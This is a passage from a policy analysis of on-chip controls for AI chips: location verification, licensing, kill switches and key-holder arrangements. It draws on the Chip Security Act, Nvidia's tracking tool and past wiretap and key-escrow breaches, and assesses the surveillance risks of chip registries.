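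How much such records reveal depends on the design. A bare count shows the size of a job. Patterns in chip activity and in the traffic between chips can show whether the job is AI training. A more detailed check could show whether the training data contained material on building weapons. Cryptographic methods might let a developer prove a single such fact without handing over the data or the model, but doing this across thousands of chips at once is still an open research problem.

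To enforce a compute threshold, a regulator needs to know which chips worked together as well as how many operations each one performed. If 10,000 chips each perform 10²¹ operations on the same model, the total is 10²⁵, the level at which extra duties begin under the EU's AI Act. No single chip's record would look unusual, and a developer could leave out some of the records.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit how chips connect to one another. In the first, the manufacturer assembles a fixed set of chips that exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. The chips stop working if they detect unauthorised changes. This makes repairs awkward because chips in large clusters break regularly and somebody has to authorise the replacements. In the second, each chip checks the identity of every other chip before exchanging data and can connect to only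 a limited number of them. Only a trusted body such as a regulator can change that limit. If it lowers the limit, the chips automatically reduce or cut their communication.

An adjustable cap is close to a kill switch for a cluster. If someone lowered it, every chip would keep running, and an owner with small jobs might not notice. But a company halfway through training a large model would lose the use of its cluster.

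Limits like these could develop from ordinary security features. Nvidia's H100 already has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the host computer, which helps protect a customer's data. Similar circuits on the links between chips would make it harder to steal a model while it is training. They would also let whoever issued the decryption keys decide how many chips could work together. A buyer might want the encryption but object to this cap, even though much the same hardware would provide both.

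### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid, signed licence that expires. This licence is a small digital file, unrelated to the export licences that governments issue to companies. As O'Gara and colleagues explain, it specifies how much work the chip may do and which chip it applies to, and it carries a serial number so that nobody can use it twice. The chip checks the issuer's signature against a public key stored in unalterable memory. A meter then counts down the allowance, and when the allowance runs out, the chip shuts off or slows down until the owner loads a new licence. Intel already sells a commercial version, Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock certain processor functions.

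Licensed use could be measured in clock cycles. A chip running continuously at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up a licence for 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles in about 30 days.

A licence that a chip needs in order to run meets the definition of a kill switch, though one that works with a delay, because the issuer can stop the chip from elsewhere by refusing to renew. A supporter might say it is no more a kill switch than the expiry date on a driving licence, because nobody sends the chip a signal to stop, and the owner knows about the licence, can see when it will run out, and can plan for it.

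An owner can block a remote shutdown command by disconnecting the chip from every outside network, as some data centres do for security, but a disconnected chip that needs a licence would still stop when the licence expired. Licensed chips would also stop if the issuer failed to renew their licences, even if nobody intended to shut them down. A bankrupt issuer or a budget dispute that closed a government office could therefore stop as many chips as a hostile official could.

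The delay gives the owner some protection, and a longer licence gives more. Judge Lin's injunction against the Pentagon came 22 days after Anthropic received the department's letters, which is fast for a court. If officials decide against renewal at a random point in a 30-day licence, the chance that the owner still has at least 22 days left is 8 in 30, or about 27%. With a 90-day licence it is 68 in 90, or about 76%, and with a seven-day licence it is zero. Officials could also time a refusal for the day before expiry. Regulators who worry about smuggling will prefer short licences, which make a stolen chip useless sooner but also give the owner less protection.

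### The four tests applied

The answers below assume that the government announces the requirement. If it kept a mechanism secret, the owner would not know about it or have consented to it.

| Mechanism | Does the owner know? | Did the owner consent? | Can the owner remove it? | Can an outsider stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Yes | Yes if it is optional, otherwise only by buying the chip | The owner can block it, but a silent chip looks like a smuggled one | No, unless a failed check triggers a lock |
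| Metering and attestation | Yes, though perhaps not how much the records reveal | Yes if it is optional, otherwise only by buying the chip | Not if the meter is in protected hardware | No |
| Limits on linking chips | Yes | Only by buying the chip | No, because tampering disables the chip | Partly, since a lower cap breaks up a cluster |
| Offline licensing | Yes | Only by buying the chip | No | Yes, by refusing to renew |
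| Remote disabling | Yes, but perhaps not who can use it or when | Only by buying the chip | Not if it is in hardware | Yes, if the command reaches the chip |

Consent is the least satisfactory of the four tests. A company that buys a chip after reading about its functions has legally agreed to them. But Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and if a law covered every supplier, switching to a competitor would not avoid the function. Because buyers may have so little choice, it matters a good deal whether the function can be removed. A required check is easier to remove from software than from hardware, because an update can delete it if the law changes.

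By these tests, a published location check that a customer has chosen to install is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. If a law imposes the check on people who don't want it, it is at least arguably a backdoor, although it discloses only a location and a signature. Offline licensing and remote disabling are kill switches, whatever their purpose.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball regards on-chip governance as a mandated vulnerability. This description fits remote disabling, since anyone who stole the means of sending the command could use it just as its lawful holder could. It fits a software location check less well. Such a check adds code for an intruder to attack and reveals where the chip is, but it gives the check's rightful operator no control over what the chip does.

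### From the first Chip Security Act to the second

The bill before the US Congress started out closer to a kill switch than it is now. The Senate text of May 2025, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Exporters would have had to promptly report any credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

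In a second stage, the Commerce and Defense Departments would have studied further mechanisms within a year, including ways to verify workloads and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The permitted aims included any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary of Commerce considered appropriate. If the Secretary then judged a mechanism suitable, the Commerce Department would have had to require it within two more years. A law against smuggling could therefore have led from locating chips to disabling them, for purposes that Congress had barely limited.

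The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected to this passage in particular. American and allied customers buy the same chips, so an attacker who learned to exploit the mechanism might locate the chips in military systems and essential services, or switch them off.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a much-revised version on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsors the House bill. The committee's text doubled the first deadline to one year. It also moved the deadline for studying "enhanced" mechanisms from one year to two and let the department decide whether to require them afterwards, as Rehman's comparison of the two texts shows. If Congress enacted that version in December 2026, the first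 requirement would be due by December 2027 and any enhanced mechanism might not arrive until about the end of 2030.

The revised bill also gives the department a choice of methods. Huizenga offered a closely related text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), and it lists four:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
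- periodic statements, by an American company or another that the department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by timed replies, using software or firmware
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden country

Neither of the first two options puts anything in the chip. Rehman, who wants a stricter law, points out that a company that knows when an audit is coming can move whatever it wants to hide. The least intrusive option may therefore not be the most reliable.

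### The clause on kill switches

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, urged committee members to vote for the bill and told them that a rule of construction "ensures" that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. The June text has such a rule, but its wording is weaker. Under that rule, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

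Read literally, this means Congress is not ordering the department to require kill switches, but it does not plainly forbid the department to require one as an enhanced mechanism. A chipmaker would argue in court that Congress obviously meant to exclude kill switches, and might well win. But the same list of rules leaves the department's other enforcement powers under export law untouched. Officials who wanted an off-switch in chips going to a particular customer might try to make it a condition of that customer's export licence, and an applicant with no right to a licence would find it hard to refuse.

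Other provisions do narrow the power. The June text no longer lists workload checks or changing the functionality of smuggled chips as subjects for later study, though the department may still examine any other method it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The text also drops the open-ended reference to foreign policy objectives. The section may not be read as directing the department to mandate a location check that requires physical changes to hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. A location check in software would be less durable than one built into a circuit, and Congress could end it without replacing any chips.

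The June text is also looser on reporting than the committee's March version. Under the March version, the final regulation had to require companies to tell the department when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries. Under the June text, the regulation "may include" this requirement. But both versions let the department keep what is in effect a registry of the location and current user of every exported chip the law covers.

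The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten more employees and $12 million up to 2031. The office also finds that the bill's mandates would cost companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold in federal law, but this finding covers only the duty to supply information. The office does not count the security mechanisms as a mandate, because exporters already need a licence, with no presumption of approval. It therefore does not estimate how much chipmakers would spend on building and running the mechanisms.

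Congress has not yet enacted any version of the Chip Security Act. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the negotiators needed, and they expected to publish the package within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. Its effect will depend heavily on which wording the negotiators chose.

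### What Nvidia said and what it did

In August 2025, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which it denied that its chips contained any of these and said they never should. Nvidia argued that a built-in control would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. It cited the Clipper chip, a failed American attempt in the 1990s to build government access into encryption hardware, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

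Nvidia's argument is strong against functions that can stop a chip but weaker against location checks, which Nvidia hardly discusses in its statement. Nvidia approved of software that helps customers monitor and repair their systems, provided it runs with the customers' "knowledge and consent". It also said that a phone's option for finding it when lost is not a backdoor, because the user controls it. By that standard, a location check in software is acceptable as long as it is voluntary.

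The public dispute then moved to whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association raised doubts about feasibility in March 2026, and on 12 November MIT Technology Review published Representative Foster's account of what Nvidia had privately told him. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

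Foster cosponsored the bill, so he has a stake in its passage. Both accounts could be true, since a company might be able to locate its chips but doubt that it could do so reliably for millions of them by a legal deadline. But one of Nvidia's own products gives Foster's account some support. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

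Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026, when it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia had good reason to look cooperative, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in Congress days later about the smuggling of chips to China. The News International's *Nvidia announces new chip tracking rules before Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill testimony* (2026) connects the announcement to the testimony.

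This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible in general, but determined smugglers might still evade them. A neocloud that wants more chips from Nvidia has good reason to leave the software alone, while a smuggler would try to disable or spoof it. O'Gara and colleagues expect that mechanisms meant to work against hostile owners will need unusually reliable protection against tampering.

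The requirement also changes how Fleet Intelligence does on the four tests. The software is no longer optional for these customers, so their consent now amounts to accepting Nvidia's terms for doing business with them, and they can't remove it without breaking those terms. Because Nvidia made the change openly, it is not function creep in Koops's sense. But within a year, a tool for helping customers run their data centres became a tool for government audits, before Congress had passed a law requiring it.

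### Whether reporting leads to disabling

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say they want to know where chips go. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, says he wants assurance that exported chips will not reach the Chinese military. Supporters also argue that reliable checks would make trade freer. The 2025 bill anticipated larger and faster shipments to friendly countries, and O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a third country through which smugglers send chips to China. The United States might otherwise stop all sales to that country, but location checks could let its honest customers keep buying.

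Critics fear that a requirement for chips to report their location will be followed by a power to disable them. This is technically plausible because a remote off-switch needs most of the same parts as a proper location check: an identity for each chip, a key that the owner cannot copy, protected firmware, and servers that the chip responds to. Once those parts exist, adding a stop command takes much less work than building an off-switch from scratch, and officials can no longer say that it would take years.

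There is also a political case for a remote off switch. Suppose the department learns that 5,000 chips sold to a company in Malaysia are now in Shenzhen. It can fine the exporter and refuse future licences, but the chips will keep working for their new owner. Members of Congress would very likely ask why nobody can turn them off. O'Gara and colleagues already suggest that regulators could find out where chips have ended up and deactivate those in forbidden countries.

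So far, the bill has moved away from disabling chips. Between May 2025 and June 2026, its sponsors dropped the study of ways to change how smuggled chips function, made enhanced mechanisms optional and added the clause on kill switches. Industry opposition was probably a major reason, and it would presumably return if a later Congress proposed an off-switch. One bill over 13 months is only weak evidence against the idea that reporting naturally leads to disabling.

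Not requiring location checks also has risks. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act and a measure that would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the push for tighter limits to the scandal around the company. If lawmakers can't find out where chips go, they may prefer bans, or the next smuggling case may lead them to demand stronger on-chip controls than they would have accepted before.

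The likelihood of a later off-switch therefore depends a good deal on how companies meet the first requirement. Site audits create an inspectorate but leave nothing in the chip for a later government to build on. Timed replies in software create some of the parts of an off-switch, though Congress could still have them removed. Protected hardware that holds keys the owner cannot reach would make an off-switch easiest to add and hardest to remove. It would also resist smugglers best, so people who want location checks to work will keep asking for it.

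## Who holds the keys to on-chip controls

An on-chip control that accepts signed commands will carry out commands from anyone who has the signing key. Critics therefore expect unauthorised users, such as a foreign intelligence service or a bribed employee, to end up using it. Their evidence comes mostly from communications, where governments have pressed companies since the early 1990s to build in official access. The evidence includes a chip that no outsider is known to have broken into and two sets of intrusions that reached telephone companies' wiretapping systems.

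### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone attachment that would encrypt calls well enough to defeat the wiretaps of the time. US officials worried that criminals would use it, and they persuaded AT&T to switch to encryption designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). The government announced the new chip, called Clipper, in April 1993. Matt Blaze, who was a young researcher at AT&T when the company adopted the chip, describes how it worked in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

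Clipper relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. At the start of each call, the chip sent its serial number and the key for that call, locked so that only the chip's permanent key could open it. Police with a warrant would record the call, read the serial number and ask two agencies for their shares of the permanent key, both of which were needed.

The two agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department, according to an archive kept by EPIC, an American privacy group. Both were part of the executive branch, so a president who wanted a key could have pressured them. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a 1996 warning that democracies occasionally elect very bad people, and that "the wrong technology infrastructure" could let such a government watch everything its opponents did.

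In 1994 Blaze found a way to use the Clipper chip's strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA quoted in *A history of backdoors* (2015), later pointed out that this discovery cast no doubt on the security of the encryption itself. The flaw let users evade government access but did not help eavesdroppers listen in. Clipper is therefore weak evidence that intruders will take over official access. It also had few users to spy on. AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with it, and each unit cost more than $1,000.

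Clipper is better evidence about the risks of secret design. The NSA classified the cipher and the details of the escrow mechanism, so outsiders could not review them before the launch. Blaze found the flaw by experimenting with a sample card the agency had given him. An on-chip control could fail in the same way, letting the owners it was meant to restrain evade it while everyone else still faced its drawbacks.

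*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) treats Blaze's discovery as the final blow to the Clipper chip, which engineers, privacy groups and industry already opposed. But officials kept pursuing key escrow in other forms. After 1996 they offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they agreed to retain keys, and dropped that condition only later in the decade. Officials who wanted an off-switch in AI chips could try the same bargain. They would have more leverage, because buyers of advanced AI chips have few other suppliers, whereas foreign buyers in the 1990s could easily get encryption made elsewhere.

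### The taps on Greek ministers

In January 2003 Vodafone Greece received new software for its telephone switches from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. The software included code that could copy a call to a second line for the police. Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* that Ericsson sold a separate program for managing such taps. Operators entered each warrant in it, and auditors could compare the list of warrants with the taps actually running. Vodafone had not bought this program, so its network could tap calls but lacked the usual way to detect improper taps.

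Between 4 and 10 August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed software that directly operated the tapping code in three telephone exchanges. They copied calls from about 100 phones to other mobile phones they controlled. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy. The taps ran for about seven months. They were discovered because the intruders updated their software in January 2005 and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving, which led Ericsson to investigate.

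Vodafone then made the culprits harder to catch. Its chief executive ordered technicians to remove the rogue software on 8 March 2005, which almost certainly warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones. An upgrade that July erased access records, and the company destroyed its visitors' books, as it routinely did. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote their account in 2007, nobody had established who was responsible or whether an insider had helped.

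This case directly supports the critics, and it also bears on the proposal to install on-chip functions now and decide later how to use them. When the intruders arrived, Vodafone had no lawful use for the tapping code and no operators working with it who might have noticed something odd. If a government put an unused function in every AI chip, somebody would have to audit it from the first day, and the budget for that audit would be easy to cut while the function was unused.

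### Salt Typhoon

Since 1994 the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required American telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap them. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into several of these companies. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed in November that hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records and some private communications, and had copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders (FBI and CISA, 2024).

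The Salt Typhoon intrusions lasted about two years and reached at least nine American companies and their systems for handling wiretap requests, according to Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports that the hackers got into about 80 providers in the US and abroad, and into the communications of some 150 prominent targets, including people close to Donald Trump.

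A senior FBI official told reporters that the wiretap systems were one target among several and that the hackers did not always enter through them. At two of the companies, the hackers explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. They could probably have stolen most of the call records even without the 1994 act. But the act led each company to collect information about government investigations in one place, and a foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn whether its agents were being watched.

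The access stayed in place, but efforts to protect it fell behind. As of the end of 2024, the 1994 act had not been formally updated since a review in 2005. Biden administration officials said that prompt software patches, monitoring for unusual activity and stronger administrator logins would have made the hacking much harder, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. Regulators adopted binding security rules after the attack, but Republican officials scrapped them about a year later. In September 2026 two senators proposed voluntary standards instead.

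Gallagher (2026) reveals in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that CISA had also commissioned a report that warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks. CISA was the agency best placed to raise the alarm, but it kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that publication would have given Congress time to prevent the intrusions. He may be overstating this, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through a weakness in telephone signalling that the report had identified, although one of them said the hackers used it for some early reconnaissance.

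The risk would remain if the government held the keys instead of companies. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating an intrusion into one of its own systems, which held surveillance results and personal details of people under investigation (Associated Press, 2026). The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident" in March (Insurance Journal, *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’*, 2026). The notices to Congress did not name a culprit.

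### The case against built-in access

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, give the best-known technical argument against such access. The fifteen computer scientists, Blaze among them, were answering American and British officials who wanted a way to read encrypted messages and phones. They expected three general problems:

- **Lost protection for old messages.** Good systems delete each key after use, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Official access requires somebody to keep keys that still work.
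- **Complexity.** Every added feature can interact with others and create a flaw. Because police use such access secretly, it is also hard to test.
- **Concentration.** Whoever stole the official keys would get everything that the officials could get. Security engineers normally protect such valuable keys by storing them offline or splitting them among several people, but police wanted access too quickly for that.

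Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, apparently for money. When the NSA tested telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one submitted. The NSA's result deserves more weight than a list of scandals, which exaggerates how often systems fail because break-ins are more likely to make news than uneventful years. The NSA's tests were not limited to switches that had already failed. Still, a security problem does not always lead to a break-in, and many telephone companies may have run wiretap systems for years without losing control of them.

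The argument about old messages hardly applies to AI chips, because a location check stores no messages. Somebody who broke into the server would learn where chips are, which matters for military sites but much less for a commercial data centre whose address is public. Detailed records of what chips compute would be more valuable to an attacker.

On-chip controls also depend less on secrecy than wiretaps do. A government can publish the design of an on-chip control and invite people to attack it, which it can hardly do with a particular wiretap. The Greek taps lasted seven months because the victims' phones worked normally, whereas a data centre's owner would notice at once if an intruder shut it down. But an intruder who had stolen the means to shut it down could wait to use them until a war, when the owner would notice too late.

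The complexity argument made by Abelson and colleagues applies in part to on-chip controls. They were worried about hundreds of thousands of software developers, whereas a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips. But they also observe that fixing a security flaw in hardware already sold is expensive and often infeasible.

The remaining concern, concentration, carries over almost completely, since one set of keys could control millions of chips. The risk depends heavily on how fast the control must act. If rules for chips change every few months, several people can each sign with a key kept offline. An off-switch meant to stop a dangerous training run within minutes would need keys that are always ready, which would make it close to the kind of system that the computer scientists condemned.

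What a thief could do with a stolen key also depends on what the key signs. A key for offline licences would let the thief permit any chip to run, which would defeat the control but would not stop anyone's chips. If the chips held the matching public key in unalterable memory, as in the design described earlier, the issuer could not simply replace it, and the control might be useless for the rest of those chips' lives. A key for shutdown commands would let the thief turn off other people's computers, so the risk of sabotage that critics warn about is greatest with shutdown keys.

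Some of this danger already exists. Nvidia signs the firmware that its data-centre chips will run, and a thief with Nvidia's signing key might be able to install firmware that disables the chips. Abelson and colleagues note that the Stuxnet malware relied on signing keys issued to legitimate companies. A new control adds to this risk if its keys exist alongside the manufacturer's. It could reduce the risk if the manufacturer also needed other people's signatures before changing the firmware.

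### FlexHEG

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose FlexHEG, a design that would work this way. It is meant to let rival countries check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI without trusting one another. Onni Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report that argued for building on-chip functions early.

Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small second processor. A follow-up, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), calls this the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could inspect, encrypt or block them. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erased the secret keys and permanently disabled the AI chip.

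The guarantee processor could give inspectors a signed conclusion instead of raw data. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations. Each processor in a cluster could count the work of its own chip, and together they could add the counts over encrypted links and sign a single statement that the total was below the cap. An inspector would need only that statement, not the training data, the model or the records of individual chips. This should be easier than proving the total by cryptography alone, but the inspector has to trust the hardware, because a compromised processor could sign a false statement and the signature would still be valid.

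Petrie and colleagues want the whole mechanism to be open source, so that anyone could look for hidden functions. Chips would report to a regulator only if the owner had reviewed and permitted it, and they could run in a data centre cut off from outside networks. The guarantee processor would accept a change to its rules only if a minimum number of authorised parties had signed it, such as three out of five. The owner could compile the new firmware from the published code before installing it.

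To make owners install new rules, the proposal suggests that chips might have to take an update every three months or stop working. By the tests in the previous section, that is a kill switch with a delay, and the signers could also shorten the interval. Petrie and colleagues recognize the danger that owners would have to accept ever more restrictive rules, so they propose letting every chip return permanently to a simple set of rules that only limits cluster size.

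This escape would suit a university with a few dozen chips but would do little for a company training a leading model on 20,000 chips, because the limit on cluster size would still apply.

The hardware is also unproven. FlexHEG is supposed to withstand attacks by governments, but physical attacks have defeated some commercial secure hardware. In 2024 its designers were confident that some version would work but uncertain how secure it could be at an acceptable cost. A demonstration unit made from standard parts for less than $5,000 was in development, but it was not intended to meet all the security requirements. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds requirements such as a reliable internal clock, and suggests certifying the guarantee processor much as laboratories already certify other security hardware. FlexHEG would combine on-chip counters with a hardware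 off-switch, and Ansari rates neither as having a working prototype yet.

### How much protection several key holders give

Suppose five people or organisations hold keys, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupted over some period. That is roughly what a 2% yearly chance comes to over five years. If a single holder could change the rules alone, the chance of misuse would be 10%. If any three of the five had to sign, and their chances were independent, misuse would require at least three corrupt holders:

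10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five holders are corrupt. They add up to about 0.9%, less than a tenth of the risk with a single key.

Requiring more signatures reduces misuse further but makes it easier to block a legitimate change. The table assumes that each holder also has a 10% chance of refusing to sign a legitimate change. A holder who is bankrupt, on strike or unreachable counts as refusing. The last column adds a 10% chance that one government decides to abuse the system and can force three of the five holders to sign.

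| Signatures needed | Misuse, independent holders | Legitimate change blocked | Misuse, one government can coerce three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 10.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% | 1.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.1% |

If the government can coerce three of the five key holders, a three-of-five rule is no safer than a single key. Even if it could coerce only two, the chance of misuse would be about 3.5%, four times the chance with independent holders. Clipper had this weakness because both of its key holders answered to the same president. Splitting the keys among three American companies would have it too, because the government could put the same kind of pressure on each of them that the Commerce Department put on Anthropic.

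Key holders can also fail together for technical reasons. The Salt Typhoon hackers broke into at least nine separately run American companies, many of which lacked the same basic protections. If five key holders bought the same secure storage from one supplier, a single flaw could expose all five keys. The holders would need to use different equipment as well as be under different governments. Using different equipment costs more, and each holder could make different mistakes with it.

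A unanimous rule does well in the misuse column but works badly with compulsory updates. If chips needed a newly signed update every three months and each attempt had a 41% chance of failing, the chance of a year without a failure would be 0.59⁴, or about 12%. A failure would stop or limit owners' chips even though nobody had abused anything. With a three-of-five rule, the chance of a year without a failure is about 97%. The 10% figures are invented, and the calculation treats each attempt as independent, although real holders who refused once would probably refuse again. Still, a rule that protects owners from bad commands can leave them without the updates their chips need.

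### Appointing the holders and checking the chips

The calculation assumes the five holders have already been chosen. Abelson and colleagues asked whether the United States and China could ever agree on one body to hold both countries' keys, and whether French and German organisations would use systems that gave the American government access. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the signers could be parties to an international process, but their design works the same way whoever the signers are. Whether multilateral control would make other countries more willing to accept such chips is a separate question.

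The manufacturer would probably load the first set of public keys at the factory, so the companies that design and make the chips, and the governments with power over them, would have a large say in who the first holders are. If any three holders could later change the list, three corrupt ones could expel the other two and appoint allies. But if nobody could change it, a holder that went bankrupt or fell under a hostile government would keep its vote for as long as the chips lasted. Requiring four signatures to change the list and three to change the rules would help, though four holders would still be vulnerable to the shared failures described above.

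The key holders would also need enforceable duties. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) points out that in ordinary escrow, such as holding a document until a sale is complete, the parties can see all the terms and the law binds the agent. A key holder might serve chip owners in dozens of countries, and an owner could find it very hard to sue a holder in another country.

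Even honest key holders could not guarantee that the factory had built what the designers published. An owner can compile open-source firmware and compare it with the firmware on the chip, provided the chip reports its contents accurately. Circuits are harder to check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests comparing the published design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. If a scan required opening the enclosure, the chip would disable itself as intended, so each test would use up an expensive product.

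Random scans are good at finding widespread changes. If a manufacturer had altered 1% of its chips, scanning 300 would find at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. But a government that wanted to spy on or sabotage one customer would alter far fewer. If 100 chips in a million were altered, scanning 300 would find one only about 3% of the time.

Buyers could detect altered chips much more reliably by testing their own deliveries. If all 100 altered chips went to one customer in a shipment of 1,000, scanning 30 chips from that shipment would find at least one about 96% of the time. But few buyers have the equipment to scan an advanced chip, so most would have to send samples to a laboratory and trust its results. The scans could also check only the parts with a published design. FlexHEG would open the guarantee processor to inspection, but Nvidia keeps the design of the AI chip beside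 it secret.

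## Registries and reporting as sources of surveillance and commercial advantage

Many AI controls would only require someone to record who owns which chips, or what a company plans to train, and report it to an authority, with no special circuit or signing key. Some governments already keep such records, which are cheaper than on-chip controls and easier to abolish. But if someone else has copied the records, abolishing the registry does not remove the copy.

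Critics worry about surveillance of users and the loss of commercial secrets, and a record can cause either harm without the other. The police could be interested in when a journalist logged in to a rented server, information that is no use to a competitor. A rival, a firm that officials favour or a foreign spy could benefit from a file on how a company guards its best model, even though the file contains nothing about private citizens.

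### Four kinds of record

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Record | Who reports to whom | Main contents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ownership registry | Makers, sellers and owners of chips, to a government or an international body | Type, number, location and owner of chips | Proposed. The Chip Security Act would create something close to one for exported chips |
| Training-run reports | Developers and owners of large clusters, to a government | Training plans, security measures, safety tests | The US scheme ended in January 2025. An EU duty to notify is in force |
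| Cloud customer checks | Customers to their cloud company, which passes some facts to a government | Identity, ownership, payment | A broad US proposal of 2024 is not in force. A narrower US export rule has applied since 19 November 2026 |
| Registers of models and algorithms | Developers, and some public bodies that use AI, to a regulator that publishes part of the record | Purpose, data, how the system works | China's has operated since 2022. The EU has enacted one but has moved to delay the main duties until December 2027 |

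Checks on cloud customers carry the greatest risk of surveillance, because ordinary people and small organisations rent servers. Training-run reports contain the most valuable secrets, but very few companies file them. A chip registry seems harmless by comparison, since it contains little more than a list of hardware.

### What a chip count and two dates reveal

Suppose a rival learns from a registry that a company has 100,000 AI chips in one cluster, and learns from other records that a training run lasted 90 days. The chip's top speed, 10¹⁵ operations per second, is on the manufacturer's website. Chips in large clusters spend much of their time waiting for data, so the rival assumes that they achieve 40% of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, which gives:

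100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about 15 times the outside estimate for GPT-4. The rival has guessed the utilisation, but the total doesn't depend on it very much. It is 2.3 × 10²⁶ at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10²⁶ at 50%.

A rule of thumb from research at DeepMind in 2022 extends the inference to the model's size and the amount of training data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. The most efficient mix is about 20 tokens per parameter. If the company followed that rule, its model would have about 1.6 trillion parameters and about 32 trillion training tokens. Many developers no longer follow it, because they use designs that activate only part of the model at a time and spend much of their compute on later stages of training. The estimate of total compute is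 therefore much more reliable than that of the model's size. Both would be too high if the company had split the cluster between several projects.

A rival could learn much of this without a registry. Outsiders estimated GPT-4's compute even though no government had published a chip count. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 125 megawatts before cooling, based on the per-chip power figure from Sastry and colleagues, and the local electricity company would almost certainly notice that load. Rivals would learn more from a registry about clusters spread over several sites and about chips that have been bought but not yet delivered.

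### The American reports on training runs

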